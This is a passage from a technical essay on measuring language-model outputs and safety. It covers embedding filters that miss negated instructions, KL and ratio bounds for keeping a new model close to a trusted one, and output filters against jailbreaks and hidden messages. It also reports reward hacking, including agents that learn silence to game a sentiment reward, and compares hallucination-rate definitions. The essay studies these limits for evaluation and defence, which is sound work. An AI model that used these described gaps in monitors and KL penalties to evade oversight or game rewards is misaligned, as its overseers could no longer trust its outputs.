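The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the answer and averages these similarities to get recall. Pairing in the other direction gives precision, and F1 combines the two. In tests on machine translation, Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore generally agreed with human ratings better than existing scores did.

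But averaging can hide a wrong year. Suppose the four shared words of the bridge example match at 0.98 and "1923" matches "1932" at 0.70. The average is still (4 × 0.98 + 0.70) ÷ 5 = 0.92, and in a longer answer the wrong year would lower the average even less.

Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, found that BERTScore gives 0.97 to two sentences that report revenue increases of 2 and 20 per cent. It also rated increases of 4 and 40 per cent as more similar than increases of 3.56 and 4 per cent. When the researchers made several random changes to a number in one sentence, BERTScore rated the version with the smallest change as closer to the original than the version with the largest in 92 per cent of cases. But a threshold has to work across different sentences, and accuracy across sentences was 67 per cent for random changes and 48 per cent for rule-based changes such as shifting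 a date. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of these failures may be due to the test itself, which compares changes by absolute size and so treats a change from 10 to 15 as smaller than one from 10,000 to 10,050.

*MedMeta* (2026) reports a similar problem with whole conclusions. Six models summarized the findings of real medical studies and of versions with those findings negated. The average BERTScore ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 for the real studies and from 0.840 to 0.845 for the negated ones.

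### One embedding for the whole text

An embedding model can also convert a whole sentence or document into a single list of numbers, often about a thousand. The cosine between two texts' lists measures their similarity, and one minus the cosine measures their distance.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The negation was closer to the original in eight of nine models, and the two were equally close in the ninth. This example is worse than the typical case. Over all pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation about 77 per cent of the time. But among pairs rated as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time. Cao points out that standard similarity ratings mainly reflect topic, which a sentence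 and its negation share.

Numbers cause even more trouble. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen embedding models on 1,000 questions, such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, and a model was correct if it placed the right answer closer to the question. The models were correct 54 per cent of the time on average, and only 50 per cent with four-digit numbers. The questions did not include dates, but the result gives little reason to expect these models to reliably distinguish 1932 from 1923.

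The largest test of small factual changes is Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*. A language model wrote two versions of each source text: a near-copy with one altered fact, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium", and a rewrite that was supposed to keep every fact. In 99.58 per cent of 8,327 test cases, the embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite. Average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. The test was hard because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, while the near-copies were the same length. It covered only one small embedding model, and nobody checked by hand that the rewrites were accurate.

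Frias examined a deployed filter that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. Its drift score is one minus the cosine, and the filter flags any rewrite that scores above 0.4. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and its drift score was only 0.04.

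A stricter threshold would not have helped much. Even at the best threshold for the test data, the share of bad rewrites caught and the share of good ones approved averaged less than 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The filter was particularly poor at detecting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must".

Frias also found that some embeddings carry information about whether an instruction has been reversed. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models placed the paraphrase closer in roughly 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons. However, the best threshold depended heavily on how many words the texts shared, and a filter with one fixed threshold cannot adjust for that. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type for each task, and only one person labelled them.

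### A detector with a guaranteed detection rate

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested distances on retrieval systems, which fetch documents and give them to a language model to answer from. A hallucination here is an answer that these reference documents do not support, even if it is true. The detector averages three scores: the embedding distance between the answer and the closest document, the share of the answer's words that have no similar word in the documents, and a score for the answer's least supported sentence from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

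Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, which chooses it from labelled examples. With 595 known hallucinations and a target of 95 per cent, the threshold is the 30th lowest score, so about 95 per cent of the examples score at least that much. If new hallucinations are exchangeable with these examples, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order, the detector should catch about 95 per cent of them too. The guarantee does not limit false alarms.

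| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The swapped answers in Natural Questions meet the separation condition. Their average score was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for faithful answers, and the two groups did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for hallucinated answers and 0.30 for faithful ones. To catch 95 per cent of the hallucinations, the threshold had to fall to 0.06, and at that level the detector flagged every faithful answer. Flagging every answer would also have met the guarantee. The WikiBio figure is uncertain because only about 19 of the 238 texts were free of hallucinations.

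Sinha calls these results "certified limits", but the guarantee covers only the detection rate. The false-alarm rates were measured for particular scores on particular datasets, so they do not prove that every embedding must fail.

The texts contained enough information for a better detector. GPT-4o-mini, given each HaluEval answer together with its document, flagged only 7 per cent of the faithful answers. It caught only 67 per cent of the hallucinations, but Sinha estimates that the embedding detector, set to catch the same share, would still flag about 78 per cent of faithful answers.

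### More references, or better embeddings

A developer could add "Traffic first crossed it in March 1932." as a second reference and keep the best score an answer gets against either. The right reply then scores well, but the wrong reply still scores 0.80 against the first reference, because adding a reference can never lower an answer's best score. It can also raise the scores of other wrong answers that nearly copy the new reference. For example, "Traffic first crossed it in March 1923." now scores 0.86.

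Extra references help when acceptable answers vary a lot. *References Matter* (2025) compared different people's summaries of the same document. Researchers normally treat these summaries as correct, yet on average they scored only 25 to 29 out of 100 on ROUGE-L against each other. The ranking of summarization systems by ROUGE changed with the choice of reference, while rankings by scores that depend more on meaning were more stable. Agreement with human ratings tended to rise with the number of references.

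For many requests, no list of reference answers could include every good answer. One good answer to "How can I cut my heating bill?" may recommend insulating the loft, and another may recommend turning down the thermostat. Two good essays can defend opposite conclusions. A short story that stayed very close to a reference story would be poor work, and most of its sentences would not be true or false in the ordinary sense.

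Correct programs can also differ widely in their text, but running them is a better test than comparing their text. For example, the formula n*(n+1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes it wrong, while a program that adds the numbers one by one is right but looks quite different. Running all three on a few inputs shows which ones work, regardless of the distance between their texts.

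Researchers have also tried to improve the embeddings. Adeola retrained the model to place true rewrites closer to the original text than false near-copies, which raised the share of correct rankings from 0.4 per cent to 29 per cent. The retrained model also gave lower scores for omissions. The similarity score of one accurate summary of a football article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, apparently because the summary left out details. Cao gave more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation, and accuracy on close paraphrases rose from 77 per cent to 82 per cent.

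*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training that pushes "I will not go to school" away from "I will go to school" but pulls "I will probably go to school" towards it. That is reasonable for measuring general similarity, but it could be a drawback for a filter on instructions, since weakened obligations were among the changes handled worst by the filter Frias examined.

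### Does an entailment model repair the fault?

An entailment model is a more promising replacement because it estimates whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, rather than measuring the distance between them. A good one should classify "The bridge opened in 1932" as contradicting "The bridge opened in 1923", however many words the two sentences share.

The developer still has to decide what to do with answers that the reference neither implies nor contradicts. The correct reply about traffic adds the month, which is not in the reference, so a rule that accepts only implied answers would reject it. A rule that rejects only contradictions would accept "The bridge opened in 1932 and collapsed in 1950." even if the collapse never happened.

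The measured results are mixed. On HaluEval, Sinha's entailment score alone flagged every faithful answer. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57 per cent of them and caught 93 per cent of the hallucinations, which is much better than the embeddings but still a high rate of false alarms. Frias tested an entailment model on rewritten instructions. It ranked a faithful rewrite above a changed one in about 83 per cent of comparisons on the first set of examples, but in only 53 per cent on a set from a separate writing session, so testing on the first set alone would have greatly overstated its accuracy.

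Even a perfect entailment model would show only whether an answer is faithful to the reference. If the reference gave the wrong year, the model would reject every answer that gave the correct year.

### Where text distances are useful

Distances work well when the acceptable answers are few and short. If a test asks only for the year in digits, a program can compare the reply with "1932" and accept nothing else. Guiding the format also helps in less strict tests. When Janiak and colleagues showed models five examples of the expected answers, grades from ROUGE and a model judge moved closer together for most of the detectors they evaluated.

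Distances are also useful for regression testing, in which developers compare a new version of a system with an earlier one. If someone has checked the earlier outputs, an identical new output is just as correct, provided the facts have not changed. Any difference shows the developers where to look. They first need to know how much the outputs vary without any change to the system, since Thinking Machines got 80 different texts from one model and one prompt. They also cannot ignore small differences, because changing 1932 to 1923 can make a correct date wrong.

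An operator can use a large distance to flag an output for human review. This works well for answers that have little to do with the source. In Sinha's test, the detector caught nearly all the swapped answers and flagged no faithful ones. The reviewer can dismiss flags caused by harmless paraphrases. But this method would not have flagged the instruction to administer the study drug, so the operator cannot treat an unflagged output as checked.

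## Is a model safe if it stays close to a safe model?

A developer can compare two whole distributions instead of two texts. The reference R is then a trusted model, such as an earlier version with a good record, and M is the model that will replace it. Suppose R writes something harmful once in a million replies. Whether being close to R ensures that M also seldom writes anything harmful depends mainly on the divergence used to measure closeness.

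### What a small KL divergence permits

Let E be any set of bad outputs, with total probability r under R and m under M. The KL divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(M‖R) = d(m‖r) + m × (KL within E) + (1 − m) × (KL outside E)

d(m‖r) = m ln(m/r) + (1 − m) ln[(1 − m)/(1 − r)]

The term d(m‖r) is the binary divergence, which compares only how often the two models produce a bad output. To derive the split, write each output's probability as the probability of its group (bad or not bad) times its probability within that group. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Since no KL divergence is negative, dropping the last two terms gives

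d(m‖r) ≤ KL(M‖R)

The inequality holds for every set E, so using it doesn't require a definition of harm. It is also as tight as possible, because the two sides are equal when M makes all bad outputs more likely by one factor and all others less likely by another.

Suppose r is one in a million and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. The largest m that satisfies the inequality is about 0.0029, because 0.0029 × ln(2,900) ≈ 0.023 and the other term is about −0.003. M could therefore fail about 3 times in a thousand, nearly 3,000 times as often as R.

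A limit of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token reply, which allows M to fail up to 41 per cent of the time. The table gives the highest failure rate per million replies that each limit permits when R fails once in a million.

| Limit on the whole reply | If the limit is on KL | If the limit is on max-divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 2,900 | 1.02 |
| 1 nat | 95,000 | 2.7 |
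| 5 nats | 411,000 | 148 |
| 10 nats | 763,000 | 22,000 |

Using a safer reference model hardly tightens a KL bound, because the bound depends on r only through its logarithm. Even if R failed once in a billion times, a limit of 5 nats would allow M to fail 27 per cent of the time. If r is one in a million, any limit above 13.8 nats allows M to fail every time. Dongre and colleagues measured a drift of about 15 from GPT-4.1, which would exceed 13.8 nats if their unit is nats.

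These are worst cases. A model may drift by 5 nats because it has become more polite, with no change in its failure rate. But the KL figure alone does not distinguish that model from one that fails 41 per cent of the time.

### A cap on the ratio, and its price

A max-divergence of k bits means that M(x) ≤ 2ᵏ × R(x) for every output x. Adding this up over all bad outputs gives m ≤ 2ᵏ × r, so M fails at most 2ᵏ times as often as R. This is the form of bound that transfers safety, because a failure that is rare under R stays rare under M when k is small.

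*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proves both this result and a similar one for KL. The KL version also assumes that the log-ratio of the two probabilities stays within a fraction ε of its average except with probability δ. Then m ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × r + δ. In the worst case above, the log-ratio is almost zero for 99.7 per cent of outputs and about 8 nats for the rest, so δ would have to be close to the failure rate, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

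A filter can enforce a cap on the ratio by blocking outputs. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, M answered "Sydney" 40 per cent of the time, four times as often as R, so a filter with a cap of 2 blocks every "Sydney" answer. If the system abstains whenever an answer is blocked, no answer appears more than twice as often as under R. If it instead redraws until an answer passes, Melbourne's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.33, or 3.3 times its reference value. Vyas and colleagues prove that redrawing adds at most log₂(1/ν) bits to the cap, where ν is the share of drafts that pass. Here ν is 0.6, so redrawing adds at most 0.74 bits.

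The filter also blocks good answers that R would hardly ever write. This is a serious drawback when R is an older or smaller model, since developers usually replace a model to get answers the old one could not give.

### Keeping a chatbot on topic

A company with a health chatbot does not want it to help with tax fraud, even when a user adds a string of odd characters that defeats its safety training. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a cap on the ratio to limit the chance of such a reply for any prompt.

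The developer first trains a small "guide" model G from scratch, only on text from the permitted domain. A large general model L then drafts a reply y to the user's prompt x. A program calculates the probability of the draft under both models and accepts it if

log₂[L(y | x) ÷ G(y)] ≤ k × N

where N is the number of tokens in the draft and k is a limit per token that the developer chooses. If the draft does not pass, L writes another. After T failed drafts, the system declines to answer.

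G calculates its probability without the prompt, so an attacker can influence what L writes but not how G scores a given text. Any draft that passes has L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), and the system has at most T chances to return it. Therefore, for every prompt:

P(system returns y) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

Suppose k = 5, T = 1, and G gives the tokens of an off-topic reply a geometric mean probability of 0.01. For a 50-token reply, G(y) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2²⁵⁰ is about 2 × 10⁷⁵, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. For a five-token reply, the bound is much weaker, about 0.003. If the tokens of an on-topic reply have a geometric mean probability of 0.05, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the reply's probability.

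Emde and colleagues tested the method, called VALID, in three domains:

| Permitted domain | Large model | Guide model | Examples of off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million parameters | Other newsgroups, film reviews |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million parameters | General-knowledge questions |

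With k set so that the filter rejected 10 per cent of on-topic texts, 95 per cent of the off-topic texts in each domain had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical system, setting k so that every off-topic test text had a bound of at most 10⁻⁵ made the filter reject 15 per cent of on-topic answers.

The score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell from 73.4 per cent without the filter to 66.7 per cent at a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct if L chose the right option and the filter accepted the dataset's own long answer, so the score does not measure the replies a user would get.

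The certificate limits the chance of each forbidden text separately. Emde and colleagues explain that nobody can list all forbidden texts and add up their bounds, so they check a finite sample. In their example, a system handles ten requests a second and its owner can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. They recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. The system handles about 315 million requests a year, so that bound is about right for one particular text. But 1,000 forbidden texts, each at the limit, could together appear about 300 times a year.

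An on-topic answer can also be harmful. A medical chatbot that recommends ten times the correct dose is on topic, and a small guide model may assign the wrong dose nearly the same probability as the right one. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that G may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that the method is probably incapable of "aligning" a model "rather than shushing it". G also scores answers without the prompt, which causes errors. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax chatbot about tax returns, but the filter might also accept it as the answer to "How often should I shower?"

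### A reference that never had access to the book

Emde and colleagues adapted their rejection rule from Vyas and colleagues' work on copyright, where the choice of reference model is unusually clear. To prove infringement in the United States, a work's owner must show that the copier had access to it. For each protected work, Vyas and colleagues therefore use a model trained without it as the reference. They call a model "k-near access-free" if its divergence from that reference is at most k bits for every work and every prompt. With max-divergence, the model's chance of producing something substantially similar to the work is at most 2ᵏ times the reference's chance, and the reference could only do so by accident.

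Training a separate reference for every work would be too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead divide the training data into two halves, so that no protected work is in both, and train models q₁ and q₂ on them. At least one of these models has had no access to any given work. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two:

p(y) = min[q₁(y), q₂(y)] ÷ Z

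Z is the sum of these minimums over all outputs. Since the minimum never exceeds q₁ or q₂, the ratio of p to either is at most 1/Z, so k is at most log₂(1/Z). Suppose q₁ recites one novel half the time, q₂ recites a different novel half the time, and otherwise they behave identically. The minimum is 0 for both novels, so Z is 0.5 and the combined model never recites either.

In an experiment with small images, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to the training data. A filter with a cap of 500 bits removed 3.5 per cent of the model's outputs, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy. In a language test, the bound from the combined model averaged 0.23 bits per token, compared with an entropy of 3.2 bits.

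If those averages held throughout a 500-token text, the total would be about 114 bits, so the model could produce a given text up to 2¹¹⁴ times as often as the reference. This can still be a strong guarantee against verbatim copying, because a model without access to a particular 500-token passage would write it with a probability of around 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. But a factor of 2¹¹⁴ guarantees nothing about a false statement that the reference makes once in a million replies. The method therefore suits copyright better than falsehoods, which are usually much more common than accidental long copies.

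Even for copyright, the guarantee is limited, because the bound applies to one prompt at a time and a user can send many. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can allow a user to recover the whole training set word for word. For example, a model could answer prompt number i with a 0 or a 1, slightly favouring the value of the i-th bit of a book. If the favoured value has a probability of 0.536 and the reference model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the max-divergence is only 0.1 bits. But taking the majority answer over a few thousand repeats of each prompt reveals nearly every bit.

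Aloni Cohen also constructs a case in which a single prompt is enough to make the combined model reproduce a work. A training method stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches the description. The model trained on the half of the data that includes the work then gives it a probability of 1, and the other model gives it a tiny probability. It is the only output that both could produce, so after division by Z the combined model returns it with certainty. This does not contradict the theorem, because Z is tiny for that prompt and the permitted k is enormous. A developer who reports only an average k would not notice how large k is for that prompt.

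He proposes to judge the user's whole interaction with the model by comparing it with what would have happened if the model had been trained without the work. Differential privacy limits how much any one item of training data can change the probability of any result. It gives a guarantee of this kind if each protected work influences at most one item, but the bound weakens as the number of works grows. With 200,000 works and a privacy parameter of 5, the bound is about 30 million times the user's risk of accidental copying.

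More recent work is easier to apply to large models. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a strong model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it mixes the two models' probabilities so that the KL divergence from the small model stays within a budget. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the starting budget is smaller if the prompt resembles memorised text. In tests on passages from 16 novels, the method closed up to 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the strong model and the small one.

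The main guarantee limits total KL, so it has the weakness described above. With a budget of 5 nats, a passage with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the small model could still appear about 5 per cent of the time. He et al. also prove a version for max-divergence, which would limit the same passage's probability to e⁻⁹⁵.

### Agreement among several models

All these methods need a reference that someone has identified as safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) weakens this requirement by assuming that at least s models in a group are safe, without knowing which ones. The paper focuses particularly on harm that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture.

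In each round, the program picks one of the models at random, draws an output y from it, and asks all the models for the probability of y. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) ÷ (average of all the probabilities)

The algorithm abstains if it has accepted no output after T rounds. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If they give an output probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the average of the two lowest is 0.009 and the average of all three is 0.010, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.009 ÷ 0.010, or 90 per cent. If a compromised model gives a probability of 0.5 to an output containing a hidden message, and the other two each give it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about 6 in a million.

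In each round, the chance of drawing y is the average of the models' probabilities for y, so the chance of drawing and accepting it is the average of the s smallest. This cannot exceed the average over the s safest models, whichever they are. Over T rounds, the risk of a bad output is therefore at most T times the average risk of the s safest models, for any definition of "bad".

The method may abstain, and how often it does depends on overlap, the sum over all outputs of the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. With three models and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after T rounds is at most 0.9ᵀ. Getting this bound below 1 per cent takes 44 rounds, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the average risk of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap may shrink exponentially with output length. If each token preserved 99 per cent of it, the overlap would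 be only 0.7 per cent after 500 tokens, and keeping the abstention bound below 1 per cent would take about 1,400 rounds.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling in what they call a sanity check, using pictures generated from 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, and a third hid a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one round to zero with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so the test did not address low overlap between independently trained models. The compromised source was also easy to detect because it gave its own output a probability of 1.

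Consensus sampling does not protect against a fault that all the models share. If every model has learned the same false claim from the web, they will agree on it. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the method's control of risk as partial and proposes a variant that tries to identify which models are unsafe for a particular task.

### KL penalties in training

Developers also use KL divergence while they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer. They then adjust the language model to get high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base model R:

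maximise: average reward − β × KL(M‖R)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero:

M(y) ∝ R(y) × exp[reward(y) ÷ β]

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a favourable interpretation of this formula. Training combines the base model, as a prior belief about good text, with the reward, as evidence, in the way Bayes' rule would. This also explains the danger, since strong evidence overrides a prior even when the evidence is wrong. Suppose R writes a certain bad output once in a million replies, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 12β higher than every other output. Training multiplies the odds of that output by e¹², or about 163,000, so the trained model writes it 14 per cent of the time. The trained model's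 KL divergence from R is still only about 1.5 nats.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when such errors make the penalty ineffective, treating the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in usefulness.

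For example, suppose the chance under R of a reward above t is 1/t³. A model that moves 1 per cent of its probability to outputs with rewards above 1,000 gains at least about 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it moves one part in 100,000 to rewards above a million, the gain is at least as large, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the chance is e⁻ᵗ instead, gaining 10 this way requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is.

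A cap on the ratio would prevent this. Outputs with rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion under R, so with a cap of 10 their probability would be at most one in 100 million.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true usefulness without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models on random token sequences, and one of them also on text from a Llama model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none that would raise the average reward much for the KL divergence they added. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have added 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

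This makes the catastrophic case less likely for models of that kind, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. It does not show that KL penalties work in general. Kwa and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, true quality fell as reward rose. They suspect that a reward model's errors and a reply's usefulness are not independent in practice, because exploiting those errors may itself make the reply worse.

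### When the reference is only an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different problem. Developers would like to keep a model close to trustworthy human behaviour, but the base model only imitates that behaviour. Suppose the humans never take some action, but the imitation takes it with a small probability because its training data cannot rule it out. A trained model that matches the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation but an infinite KL divergence from the humans.

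Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable explanation of the humans' behaviour and gives more to those with shorter programs. One explanation is that people behave as they have so far until some new kind of event occurs, then do whatever maximises the reward. No past data can refute this, because the event has not yet happened. If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, the switching explanation gets at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the same explanation without the switch. An agent can then pursue reward after the event while diverging from the imitator by only about 30 bits in total, however long it continues.

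More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. A 30-bit cap on max-divergence would allow the same behaviour, so the problem here is the reference model, not the choice of divergence.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested for the effect in an experiment. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, generated the student's side of each conversation, and an agent trained from the same base model generated the teacher's. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as measured by a small classifier. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats.

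The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher usually led to an empty reply, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent could go silent early in the conversation and stay silent with little further divergence from the base model. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model to this agent 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time. The researchers left one of the four 10-nat agents out of the comparison because it had not learned to earn much reward.

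A KL budget of 20 nats looks small when averaged over 256 tokens, at less than 0.08 nats per token. When the researchers lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget fixed, the average per token fell, but silence was at least as frequent as in the shorter ones. They conclude that developers should count total KL, not KL per token.

One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the humans gives it, much as the copyright method takes the minimum of two models. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. With high probability, such an imitator never makes an action more likely than the humans do, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to the humans. But nobody yet knows how to compute it for a large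 model, and an agent that frequently asks for help may be impractical.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

A developer who can calculate the probabilities that both models assign to an output can estimate KL(M‖R) by drawing outputs from M and averaging the log-ratio. The estimate is correct on average, but a small sample can miss the rare outputs that matter. In the first example of this section, M fails about 3 times in a thousand and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. A sample of 100 outputs has a 75 per cent chance of containing no failure, in which case the estimate is −0.003 nats, even though KL divergence can't be negative. With 1,000 outputs, the chance of missing every failure is still about 6 per cent.

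No finite sample can establish a max-divergence, because the output with the largest ratio may not be in the sample. A sample can support a weaker bound. If all 1,000 sampled outputs have a ratio of at most 2ᵏ, the developer can be 99 per cent confident that M produces outputs above this cap less than 0.53 per cent of the time. At that confidence, m ≤ 2ᵏ × r + 0.0053. To reduce the added term to one in a million, the developer would need about 5.3 million outputs, all within the cap. The bound would apply only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the sample. VALID and consensus sampling avoid this problem because they check each output's probabilities before releasing it.

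We also need an estimate of the reference model's failure rate r. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled outputs from the safe model to estimate a new model's risk before deployment. It weights each failure by the ratio M(y)/R(y), which corrects for how much more or less often the new model would produce that output than the safe model. A cap on the ratio stops a few outputs from dominating the estimate.

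Prinster and colleagues start from a strict cap and loosen it only while the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays within the user's tolerance. Simply choosing the loosest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk was underestimated by chance. They prove that their method controls the average risk with a finite sample, provided the starting model is safe and conditions do not change. The method still needs enough labelled data. If 1,000 outputs from the safe model contain no failures, its failure rate r could still be as high as 0.53 per cent, and a cap of 10 would then allow the new model a failure rate of 5.3 per cent.

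Researchers who can obtain only texts from two closed models, without their probabilities, can sort the texts into groups, for instance by topic, and compare how often each group occurs. As the split at the start of this section implies, this grouping can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. A large difference in these frequencies is therefore good evidence that the models are far apart, but a small difference is compatible with any amount of drift inside the groups.

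## What does a hallucination rate count?

To calculate a hallucination rate, an evaluator gives a model a set of questions, has a judge mark the replies, and divides the number of bad replies by some total. This requires a way to tell good replies from bad ones, but no reference model. Evaluators disagree about what makes a reply bad and about which total to use. The choice of total alone can change the rate from 18 per cent to 90 per cent for the same results.

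### Choosing the denominator

Suppose two models receive the same 100 questions. Either may abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know."

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 18 | 21 |
| Abstained | 2 | 49 |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 18% | 21% |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 18% | 41% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 90% | 30% |

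Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that a person who asks one of them gets a false answer. Dividing by attempted questions gives the chance that an answer the model gives is false, which matters more to someone who already has an answer. The last row excludes the questions the model got right, so it shows how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't produce the right one. By that measure Model B is three times better than Model A, although B gave more wrong answers.

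The measure in the last row gives odd results at the extremes. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong answer scores 100 per cent, the worst possible result, while a program that always replies "I don't know" scores a perfect 0. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the two questions it abstained on, it would still make 18 mistakes, but its rate would rise from 90 to 100 per cent.

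### A real pair of models

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that uses this last measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs it. The current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the models answer from memory. The company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

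incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Two models tested on an earlier version of the questions come close to the example above. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in September. Artificial Analysis published the top and bottom rows of this table, and the middle rows follow by arithmetic.

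| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25.1% | 65.4% |
| Wrong | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 46% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate | 28.1% | 63.6% |

Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 gave false answers to almost the same share of the questions. Fable 5 has the higher hallucination rate because it answered far more questions correctly, so its errors make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. GLM-5.2 "hallucinates less than half as often" under the benchmark's definition, but the answers it gave were more likely to be false.

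The reported hallucination rate for Fable 5 has varied. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post on arrowtsx.dev, gives 48 per cent, and an article by The Decoder, a technology news site, gives 55 per cent. GLM-5.2 had a lower rate than Fable 5 in every case. Some of the answers tested as Fable 5's also came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic passes it questions that set off its safety filters. In June, Artificial Analysis found that this happened for 9 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions.

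News reports often treat the rate as the chance of a false answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that this Google model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". But the rate's denominator excludes questions answered correctly, and the same article places the model among those that answered at least 45 per cent correctly. The denominator therefore contains at most 55 per cent of the questions, and the model answered at most 0.042 × 0.55, or 2.3 per cent, of all questions wrongly.

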